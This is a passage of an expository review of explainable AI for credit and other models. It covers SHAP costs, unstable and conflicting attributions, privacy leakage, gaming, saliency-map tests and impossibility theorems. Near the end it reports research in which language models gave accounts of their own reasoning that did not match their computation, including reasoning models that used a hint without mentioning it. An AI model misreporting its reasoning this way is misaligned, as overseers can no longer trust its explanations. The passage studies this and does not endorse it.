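Each added input doubles the number of combinations, from 1,024 with 10 inputs to 1,048,576 with 20. With 100 background cases, an exact calculation for 20 inputs would require running the model about 105 million times to explain one decision.

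### Approximating the sum

Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, uses only a sample of the combinations. It works with any model:

1. It draws some combinations of inputs and computes the model's average output for each, as in the table.
2. It fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from which inputs were known.
3. It reports the weights of this linear model as the estimated shares.

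In step 2, a combination with *s* known inputs has a weight proportional to (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. With 20 inputs, a combination with one known input has almost 50,000 times the weight of a combination with ten. If the regression used every combination with these weights, it would return the exact Shapley values.

Sampling can still be slow. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Kernel SHAP on a public credit data set with ten inputs, using 100 background cases. Explaining 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds per borrower.

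### When exact values are cheap

For a linear model with independent inputs, the sum collapses to

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight of input *i*. In a GAM, the share is similarly the height of the input's curve for this person minus its average height. Exact shares therefore cost almost nothing for models that people could already read.

Ensembles of decision trees are the main exception, since they are hard to read but have a fast, exact explanation method. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree and D the depth. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that a general sampling method would need almost two days of processor time for reasonably precise explanations on a kidney disease data set with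 333 inputs. Measuring how pairs of inputs act together would have taken more than three years.

Even the fast method takes a lot of computation at scale. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) describes a forest of 400 trees that LinkedIn used to score 20 million members every week. Explaining every score would take an estimated 14.7 hours on 100 processor cores, much longer than computing the scores. An improved algorithm would cut this to 4.9 hours by calculating part of the answer in advance and storing about 12 gigabytes of results. Deeper trees take much longer to explain. In tests with 100 trees on income data, 10,000 explanations took 2.4 seconds with a maximum tree depth of 4 and half an hour with a maximum depth of 16.

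Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for many other models. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that computing them is NP-hard for several kinds of neural network, even when a single reference case replaces the background data. For tree ensembles, the calculation is fast when the bank wants to explain a risk score that adds up the trees' outputs, but NP-hard when the ensemble returns only a class, such as "approve" or "refuse".

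The difficulty of computing an explanation also depends on how the method fills in missing inputs. Copying them from any background case ignores correlations between inputs, so it can create an applicant with a huge loan and a tiny income. A more realistic version uses only background cases that match the known inputs. Marzouk and colleagues list the exact calculation for that version as NP-hard on ordinary data sets, even for linear regression and a single decision tree.

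These results concern exact answers in the worst case. A network with ten inputs has only 1,024 combinations of them, so a computer can check them all. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) also found an efficient method for networks with two-valued weights if the layers are narrow; limiting the number of layers does not help. But a bank with a large, ordinary neural network has to accept estimates and decide how much computing to use to make them precise.

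### A million dollars a day

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) uses illustrative figures for a hypothetical credit card company to show how a small cost can add up. The company uses a model to detect fraud among 100 million transactions a day. If it spends one cent on computing to explain each result, including to customers whose payments went through, the explanations cost $1 million a day.

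The measured running times suggest that an explanation could cost far less than a cent or about a cent, depending on the model. At LinkedIn's estimated rate with the older algorithm, one core produces about 13,600 explanations an hour, so about 300 cores could handle all 100 million transactions. A cent per explanation would come to $136 an hour for each core, far more than a core costs to rent. At the rate in Hwang and colleagues' test, the company would need about 11,000 graphics processors. A cent per explanation would then come to $3.75 an hour for each processor, which is a plausible rental price.

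The company in this example could also avoid most of the cost by explaining only the transactions it flags, since few customers want to know why a normal payment succeeded. If it flagged one transaction in a thousand, it would spend $1,000 a day on explanations.

Some companies find that the time it takes to compute explanations matters more than the financial cost. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow to use. When the insurer let it finish, it mostly returned the same few unusual drivers for everybody.

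### Choosing the background data

Before computing an explanation, the bank must decide whom to compare an applicant with. Suppose a linear model adds 3 percentage points of risk per late payment and an applicant has two. Compared with the average applicant, who has one, late payments contribute 3 points. Compared with approved customers, who average 0.2, they contribute 5.4 points. Both figures are correct for their comparison group, so the bank has to choose a group, record the choice and review it as its customers change.

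The size of the background sample also affects how stable the explanations are. In an experiment with neural networks in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), random sampling made the order of 47 out of 435 pairs of inputs unstable with 50 background cases. Using 200 cases reduced that number to 18 but required four times as much computation.

One shortcut is to summarise the background as a small number of typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations then vary much less from run to run, but often differ in a consistent way from those based on all the data. For a decision tree on the ten-input credit data, they compared each explanation's three most important inputs with those from the full background. The two lists differed by more than a set benchmark in 89% of comparisons when the explanation used the summary, and in 6% when it used a random sample.

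### Explanations that change

General SHAP methods rely on sampling, so different runs can produce different reasons for the same model's decision about the same applicant. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, a neural network rejects a loan application with high confidence. The top three inputs are the loan amount, existing credit lines and duration on the first run, but savings, the checking account and credit history on the second.

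That example is more extreme than most. On the same data set, the input that usually ranked first for an applicant did so in about 96% of runs. But on the ten-input data, two runs ranked different inputs first 43% of the time. The shares barely moved, but several were so close that small changes reordered them. This does little harm if an engineer is looking at the sizes of the shares, but it matters more if the bank sends applicants a ranked list of reasons.

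Retraining the model can change the explanations too. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally changed them more than sampling did on smaller data sets, and less on larger ones. When *The Attribution Impossibility* compared 20 neural networks that differed only in their training run, the importance order was unstable for 380 of the 435 pairs of inputs. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) measured how far the five most important inputs overlap after retraining, dividing the number of inputs on both lists by the number on either. Two lists that share three of their five inputs have an overlap of 0.43 on this measure. The average overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree ensembles and 0.38 for a neural network.

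In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on the records of 30,000 credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. All had an AUC between 0.774 and 0.781. How consistently an input ranked across the models depended on its importance.

An explanation can change after retraining without being wrong. The new model may predict equally well while relying on different inputs, as the Rashomon effect implies, and an interpretable model's weights can change for the same reason. The bank still has to store each explanation with the version of the model that produced it, and be ready to explain to a customer why the reasons for refusal differ from last year's when nothing in the customer's record has changed.

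### Different versions for different readers

Developers, customers and auditors need different explanations. In Martens and colleagues' examples, a list of 100 important inputs is of little use to a refused loan applicant who needed only $200 more income to qualify. A credit officer who receives 20 SHAP values without understanding them may start ignoring an accurate model. An auditor may want formal documentation that would overwhelm both the applicant and the credit officer.

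Bhatt and colleagues describe a firm that provided explanations to lenders. Data scientists first trained a model to the accuracy they wanted. Risk analysts then reviewed its Shapley values to see whether the model used the inputs a person would use, and loan officers could consult the values for individual cases. The lenders' customer support staff could also use them to tell people what went into a decision, but the firm did not yet show the values to borrowers directly. It also planned to average the values over all refused applicants so that analysts could see the model's general behaviour.

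Averaging is harder with other kinds of data, such as images. A carmaker's supplier might want to know which parts of a driver's face a camera system relies on. One organisation in the interviews did this with heatmaps, which mark the important regions of an image. Its engineers could inspect the heatmaps for one video, but had no useful way to combine them over 100 million frames, because the same pixel shows different things in different frames.

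Counterfactual explanations add maintenance work. An organisation that checked applications for Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, found that the explanations could include impossible changes, so it built an interface where experts specify what an applicant can realistically change.

### Checking the explanations

In the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues studied, most explanations went to the engineers who built the models, partly because the explanations often clashed with expert judgement. Some organisations therefore had experts vet explanations before users saw them. Vetting takes experts' time, and it can be hard to tell whether a surprising explanation is due to a fault in the model or in the explanation itself.

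Seven years later, many practitioners still lacked a reliable way to check explanations. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge for 44.1% of them, and 38.2% had difficulty fitting explanations into their work. Another question showed that 23.5% had not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. Respondents most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented. Practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) also said that judging the quality of explanations was a key challenge.

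Yet 44.1% of survey respondents said that explanations had helped significantly, and another 32.4% said moderately. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to respond. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Still, many users seem to consider the effort worthwhile, especially for finding faults in models and understanding data.

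### What explanations reveal about people

An explanation adds information to the model's output, and some of it may concern the people in the training data. The best-studied risk is *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular person's record was used in training. If a model that predicts how a disease will progress was trained only on people with the disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that the person has the disease.

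Explanations can leak information about the data a model was trained on. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found, across a variety of data sets, that attributions based on how sensitive a network's output is to each input can leak a significant amount of information about individual training cases. They do so because they reveal how close a case lies to the boundary between two decisions. The risk is greatest when a model has overfitted, since it then responds differently to training cases than to new ones.

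According to the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attribution methods that alter the inputs are comparatively resistant to attempts to identify training cases. They run the model on unrealistic cases, which obscures the difference between training cases and others but can also make the explanation less faithful to the model.

Explanations can also expose private information beyond whether someone's data was used to train the model. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists studies in which researchers used explanations to reconstruct faces, infer a person's race or gender, or recover private inputs from Shapley values. The attack using Shapley values worked on leading commercial machine-learning services.

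Interpretable models can have this problem too. The review describes a study in which membership inference succeeded more often against decision trees and surrogate models than against the black boxes. A bank that replaces its black box with a readable tree may therefore put its past borrowers' privacy at greater risk, at least if outsiders can inspect or query the tree.

### Copying and gaming

Explanations can also help a competitor. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan, which reveals a threshold in its model. One threshold is of little use to a rival, but with enough explanations the rival may be able to reproduce the model without paying for the data and research behind it. Publishing an interpretable model would give away even more, so the risk applies to disclosure in general, not only to post-hoc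 methods.

Fraudsters can use explanations to avoid detection. Martens and colleagues imagine a card company that explains why it flagged a payment, for instance because the amount was suspiciously round. Criminals then change their habits and the model catches fewer of them. Explanations can therefore reduce a model's accuracy over time, even though they leave the model unchanged.

Explanations are riskier when people can use them to change an input without changing the outcome that the model predicts. For example, a thief might steal $487 instead of $500 to avoid detection. Adaptation is less of a concern when it also changes the outcome, as when a borrower pays off a debt to get a loan and probably becomes a safer borrower.

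Martens and colleagues do not measure how often copying or gaming happens or how much it costs. The evidence on membership inference is stronger because researchers have tested it directly, but the size of the leak varies with the model, the data and the kind of explanation. A bank would have to test its own system to find out how much it leaks.

### Defences and their price

The simplest defence is to make explanations less precise. The bank can tell the applicant that their income was too low without giving the $3,000 figure. This is still true, but the applicant no longer knows how much more they need to earn. A stricter version, *k-anonymity*, requires that the personal details in an explanation match at least *k* people.

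Another option is to add random noise. *Differential privacy* is a formal standard for this, under which including or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns very little about whether the person was included. A smaller ε requires more noise.

Adding noise to an explanation makes it less faithful. In the earlier example, the shares were 12 points for late payments, 6 for savings and 3 for loan size. If the bank adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4 points to each, savings and loan size will swap places about three times in ten. Shokri and colleagues examined this kind of conflict between privacy and explanation quality. *DeepLeak* describes an algorithm designed to give accurate explanations even with a very small ε.

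The bank can also apply the noise while training the model, which protects the predictions as well as the explanations. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) tests whether this defends against membership inference while preserving accuracy. If the noise reduces accuracy, the bank loses some of the advantage it kept a black box for.

Limiting how many explanations one person can request makes it harder to combine them, without making each explanation less faithful. But it also hinders journalists and consumer groups who want to compare many cases to see whether a lender treats people fairly.

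### Secrecy also hides faults

But withholding explanations to protect a model from competitors and criminals can also hide its mistakes. Lundberg and colleagues used explanations to monitor a hospital's model that predicts how long procedures will take, and could identify which inputs were making it less accurate over time. The model had 2,185 inputs, so an overall error rate would have shown that performance had fallen but not which inputs were responsible.

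Bhatt and colleagues report a similar case. Engineers had trained one model to detect smiles and another to detect raised cheeks. Explanations showed that the cheek model also used the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. It could therefore fail on a face that shows one without the other.

In both cases the people running the model found the fault without having to publish anything. A bank can get much of this benefit by keeping detailed explanations internal and giving customers simpler ones. That works less well when the bank has a reason to hide the fault, as it would if the model relied on gender. An outside auditor with full access and a duty of confidentiality would address this without helping fraudsters, but somebody has to pay the auditor and make sure the bank cooperates.

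### Seven causes and seven harms

Martens and colleagues bring many of these problems together in a list of seven ways in which an explanation can be bad, illustrated with credit scoring:

- *Unfaithful*: the bank cites job stability, which its model does not use.
- *Irrelevant*: the bank lists every input, though most had no effect on the decision.
- *Unstable*: two runs with different random seeds give different important inputs.
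- *Incoherent*: an applicant without technical training receives a table of SHAP values.
- *Revealing*: a counterfactual discloses the income threshold.
- *Unnecessary*: the applicant gets 100 inputs when one small change would have been enough.
- *Cherry-picked*: the bank mentions income and job tenure but leaves out that the applicant's gender also made the difference.

They then list seven harms that can follow:

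- *Wrong decisions*: a judge rejects a plea agreement because of the inputs named in an explanation, although the model predicted a low risk of reoffending.
- *Lack of adoption*: a confused credit officer ignores a model that would have improved lending.
- *Privacy violations*: a hospital employee learns about a colleague's genetic condition.
- *Leaks of intellectual property*: rivals learn how a model works. Martens and colleagues also place the fraud example here.
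- *Manipulation*: a carmaker blames an accident on the road and does not mention that its self-driving system braked late.
- *Unfair decisions*: a bank discards every explanation that would reveal illegal discrimination.
- *Missed opportunities*: a card company spends money explaining ordinary payments that it could have spent on explanations people need.

The two lists do not match one to one. For example, a wrong decision can result from an unfaithful explanation or from a faithful one that the reader misunderstands. Martens and colleagues drew the lists from the literature and their own experience, and they call for empirical studies of how frequent and severe each problem is. A bank can use the lists to decide what to check, but not to estimate how likely each harm is.

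## When does an explanation misdescribe the model?

A post-hoc explanation comes from a method separate from the model, so it can misdescribe the model even when the model's prediction about the applicant is correct. According to Rudin, some error of this kind is unavoidable.

### Rudin's argument

If an explanation matched the black box's predictions in every case and people could follow it, the bank could use it as its model and discard the black box. But if the black box is too complex to read, any simple explanation of it must be wrong in some cases.

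Suppose a bank fits a short decision tree to imitate its black-box model, and the two agree on 95% of 10,000 loan applications. The tree misdescribes the other 500 decisions. The bank can find these by running both models, but it still has no explanation to give those 500 applicants. The errors may also fall mostly on applicants who were refused, who most want an explanation. If the black box refused 1,000 applicants and all 500 errors are among them, the tree predicts approval for half of the refused applicants.

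The tree may give the wrong reasons even for the other 9,500 decisions, where it agrees with the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret model that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both, and COMPAS seems not to be linear, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated without it. Rudin and colleagues say it is still unclear whether COMPAS depends on race.

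Rudin proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, because they show how the outputs vary with the inputs but may show nothing about how the model computed those outputs.

### Partial but true

Rudin's argument works best against a surrogate that stands in for the whole model. A statement about one decision can be true even if it is too incomplete to replace the model. If the bank reruns its black box with $1,000 less debt and it approves the loan, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that they would have been approved with $1,000 less debt.

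*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also defends explanations that are partly false. Scientists learn from idealised models, such as a pendulum without air resistance, and the paper argues that simplified explanations can also give understanding if users know where the explanations are false. An engineer who has tested a surrogate may know where it is wrong, but an applicant who receives a letter from the bank usually does not know where its explanation is wrong.

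*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that nearly every method would fail an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information by definition. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is and for which cases. A surrogate that matches the model on 95% of all decisions might match it on nearly every refusal that involves several late payments, and the bank could use it to explain those.

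A true explanation may still tell its reader very little. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out what a reader can safely conclude from one:

1. Start with every model that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep the models that give this applicant the prediction the bank reported.
3. Of those, keep the models that would also produce the same explanation.
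4. Take a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is *informative* if, with some positive probability, the models left after step 3 can label the sample in fewer ways than the models left after step 2.

SHAP values are provably uninformative in this sense if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, but they become informative if the reader knows that the tree is shallow. Counterfactual explanations are also provably uninformative if the model may be any smooth function, and informative if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. An applicant who learns that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan cannot conclude that $1,500 less would have too, because a sufficiently erratic model might reject the application at that point. The applicant can draw that conclusion if the bank also guarantees that less debt never counts against anyone.

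This supports Rudin's position with a different argument, since explanations are most informative about models that are already fairly simple. But the standard is strict, because an explanation counts as informative only if a reader can use it to rule something out with certainty. Trained models are rarely as erratic as the proofs allow. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may do little harm in debugging or exploring data. They are more concerned about legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to be able to rely on explanations.

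### Two sound methods, two answers

Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant has a guarantor or sufficient savings, and 0 (refuse) otherwise. One applicant has both. A simple attribution method deletes one input at a time and records how much the output falls. Without the guarantor, the output is still 1 because the savings are sufficient, so the guarantor gets a credit of 0. The savings get 0 for the same reason.

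An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over the orders in which the inputs could become known. The guarantor and the savings each add 1 if they come first and 0 if they come second, so each has a value of 0.5.

| Method | Guarantor | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network with this pattern to argue that deletion methods can underestimate important inputs. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to criticise the Shapley value for giving positive credit to something redundant. Both calculations are correct. Deletion shows that the applicant would still have got the loan without the guarantor, while the Shapley value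 divides the credit for the approval between the two facts that could each have secured it.

A slightly different rule makes the explanation more misleading. Suppose the bank refuses only people who have high debt and no guarantor, and that all four combinations of debt and guarantor are equally common. An applicant with high debt and a guarantor is approved, and having the guarantor is enough to ensure this. The chance of approval is 75% if nothing is known about the applicant, 50% if only the high debt is known, and 100% whenever the guarantor is known. The Shapley shares are therefore +37.5 percentage points for the guarantor and −12.5 for the debt.

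Under the definition in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the debt is irrelevant here because no minimal set of facts that guarantees the approval includes it. The paper proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones. Whether this refutes Shapley values depends on how people read them. High debt lowers an applicant's chances when nothing else is known, so −12.5 is a correct average, but a reader would be wrong to think that debt affected this decision.

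In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements to such differences in what the methods calculate. Before concluding that two methods really disagree, they advise analysts to check that both explain the same output, treat missing inputs the same way, use the same baseline and have taken enough samples.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy was a factor in favor of denial according to one explanation and a factor against it according to another.

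Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. Two of them, LIME and Kernel SHAP, run the model on altered inputs. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for random variations of one case. The other four use the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The researchers measured how similarly two methods ranked the inputs using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

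For a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk scores from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same position to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

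Some of this disagreement is harmless, since two inputs with tiny shares can swap places without changing anyone's understanding. But users had no good way to deal with the rest. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations of the same prediction and asked how they would choose, in 86% of responses people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

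One response is to trust an explanation more when several methods agree. *XALIGN* (2026) shows three methods' results side by side, including for German credit data, and treats agreement as evidence that a pattern is not an artefact of one technique. The comparison helps analysts decide where to look more closely, but methods can share a weakness. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that both SHAP and LIME may run the model on unrealistic inputs, so their agreement could reflect how the model treats unrealistic applicants.

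*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods give similar results. This spares analysts from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but it also changes the model, and explanations that agree can still all be wrong.

### Testing saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. At best, the maps show which parts of the image the network used, but not why it classified the image as a dog.

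Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned:

- In the *model test*, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output. A map that describes the network should change as its knowledge disappears.
- In the *data test*, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

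When researchers randomised the network's layers, plain gradient maps changed and so passed the test. Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions using one of the network's last layers, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model.

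Two other methods gave mixed results. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its maps still showed a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original map, counting positive and negative values separately, had dropped to zero almost at once. A person judging by eye could therefore accept a map from a network that had learned nothing.

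*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the results depend on the task. The study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known which object a good map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed this time, with maps that highlighted the right object and differed visibly from those of a random network. In an image with only one object, a correct map and an outline of that object may look much alike, which could explain why the method had seemed to ignore the network. The original result is therefore a reason to test a method on the task at hand, but not to reject Guided Backpropagation everywhere. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method is accurate, since colouring pixels at random would produce different maps for different networks too.

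Comparisons between saliency maps and experts' markings are harder to interpret. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. The maps may have misdescribed the networks, or they may have correctly shown networks relying on the wrong part of the image. In either case, a doctor should not use such a map to locate the disease.

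### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of these failures do not depend on how well anyone implements the method. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have:

- A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output.
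- A method is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up one function per input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

If a model's only input is income, and it predicts a 20% risk for one applicant and 12% on average, completeness requires income's share to be +8 points. Two models can both fit these figures even if a small raise would lower the applicant's predicted risk in one and increase it in the other, as long as their predictions at other incomes keep the average at 12%. Income's share is +8 points in both, so it doesn't show whether a raise would help the applicant.

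The general theorem concerns a user who looks at an attribution and decides which of two behaviours the model shows near a given case, for example whether risk rises or falls with income. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then in the worst case

chance of recognising the first behaviour + chance of recognising the second ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, an inference that is not valid in general.

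A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data, including one on credit approval, and each of three sets of images. For 20 cases per data set, they used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. They then checked the predictions by changing the input and rerunning the network. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better than guessing on tables, but no method did much better on images.

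The experiments on images were a hard test because they treated each pixel as a separate input, and a single pixel seldom matters much. The results on tabular data are more worrying for a bank, since advice on how to get a loan depends on these questions.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simple repair, which is to decide what one wants to know and query the model directly. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the input, and a user wants to detect any change of size ε within a range of width δ. If there is such a change, n random queries find it with probability

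1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough to find it 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. But a bank that wants to know whether $200 more income would change one decision only has to run its model once more.

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies to rankings of correlated inputs. Suppose late payments and a credit score carry nearly the same information, so one accurate model relies mainly on late payments and another mainly on the score. A faithful ranking puts each model's main input first. A stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one input ahead of the other. No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The bank can avoid the contradiction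 by reporting a tie, which would also be more honest than a ranking that may reverse when the bank retrains the model.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can describe its own reasoning in plain words, without a separate attribution method. But the description is also an output of the model and may not match the computation that produced its answer.

Researchers at Anthropic found such a mismatch in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They identified readable features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and followed how these influenced one another as the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another determined that its last digit must be 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this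 method, and the model had presumably learned to describe it from human writing. The trace is itself a simplified account of the network, but the researchers tested parts of it by changing the features and observing the effect on the answer.

A separate Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages describe models from early 2025. A model can also easily use a hint without mentioning it, so written reasoning may be more faithful on problems that the model can't solve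 without writing out its reasoning.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In the study, a language model answered a question, for instance about a patient's risk of heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a related question about a different case. The explanations improved these predictions for every model evaluated. Models also benefited from access to their own workings, which suggests that the explanations contained information an outside observer could not have inferred.

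That is good evidence that self-explanations are useful, but weaker evidence that they describe the computation. Anyone who believed the account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict the model's answers to other simple sums, even though the account describes the wrong procedure. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore treats the ability to predict a model as a measure of how useful its explanations are.

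The two kinds of result are compatible because a self-explanation can help people predict most of a model's answers and still leave out the influence that matters most in a particular case. For example, a bank that asked a language model why it had recommended refusing a loan could not rely on the answer to reveal whether the applicant's name had played a part.

### Explanations chosen to look good

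So far, the people explaining the model have wanted to get it right. *Fairwashing* means presenting explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Günther's co-authors, argued in a 2023 talk (summarised by Jessica Hullman on a statistics blog) that a right to explanation gives people little protection when the explainer's interests conflict with theirs. Because accepted methods give different accounts of the same decision, a company can, without lying, choose a convenient one that is faithful by some definition but leaves out what matters.

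Sarpong and Commey also cite research in which a model discriminated on real cases while its LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations looked harmless. A harmless-looking explanation therefore does not prove that a model is fair. The research does not show how often companies use such models, which is hard for outsiders to find out.

US credit law requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warn in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that rules on explanation can become a box-ticking exercise if they don't account for what explanation methods can deliver. A regulator could narrow the lender's choice of explanation by fixing the method, the comparison group and the treatment of missing inputs in advance.

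### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even a faithful explanation only describes the model. Sarpong and Commey list statements from published papers that go further, such as that one input is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". An attribution alone cannot support such a claim. If it assigns much of someone's predicted risk to short job tenure, staying longer in the job would not necessarily make that person more likely to repay.

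Inherently interpretable models have this problem too, especially when their inputs are correlated. Suppose a bank's GAM uses two counts of late payments from different credit agencies, and the two counts are identical for every past borrower. Call each count x. The following pairs of curves add the same amount, 0.3x, to every borrower's log-odds of default:

| Curve for agency A | Curve for agency B | Sum |
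|---|---|---|
| 0.3x | 0 | 0.3x |
| 0 | 0.3x | 0.3x |
| 0.5x | −0.2x | 0.3x |

The bank cannot determine from the data which pair is right. A loan officer who saw the third pair might conclude that late payments recorded by agency B make borrowers safer. That conclusion about borrowers would be absurd, even though the plot would describe the model accurately. The choice of pair would also start to affect decisions if the agencies' records ever diverged.

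Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, demonstrated a milder version of this with seven artificial inputs. They generated the outcome directly from inputs 1, 5 and 6, but input 5 was nearly a function of input 3. They then trained GAMs with a small neural network for each curve:

| Inputs in the GAM | Error on test data |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
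| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 |

The outcome included random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model's error could be much below 0.5. The models' errors are close enough that an analyst with real data could easily choose the last model and report a clear effect of input 3, which was not in the formula for the outcome.

Some training methods penalise a GAM when its curves are correlated. If two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model use only one of them, but which one is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also built an example in which the penalty reduced the correlation but the curves remained dependent in other ways, so the separate effect of each input was still unclear. They suggest showing experts several models that predict about equally well and letting them choose using their knowledge of the subject.

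The same ambiguity affects black-box models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different types of models can make the same predictions but get different SHAP attributions, none of which necessarily identifies what drives the outcome.

A GAM's curves show exactly how the bank calculated a score, so a refused applicant can check the calculation and challenge it. To learn whether paying off a debt would make the applicant less likely to default, the bank would need evidence about what happens when people's debts change, such as an experiment or a defensible causal model.

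## Do explanations help people understand and decide?

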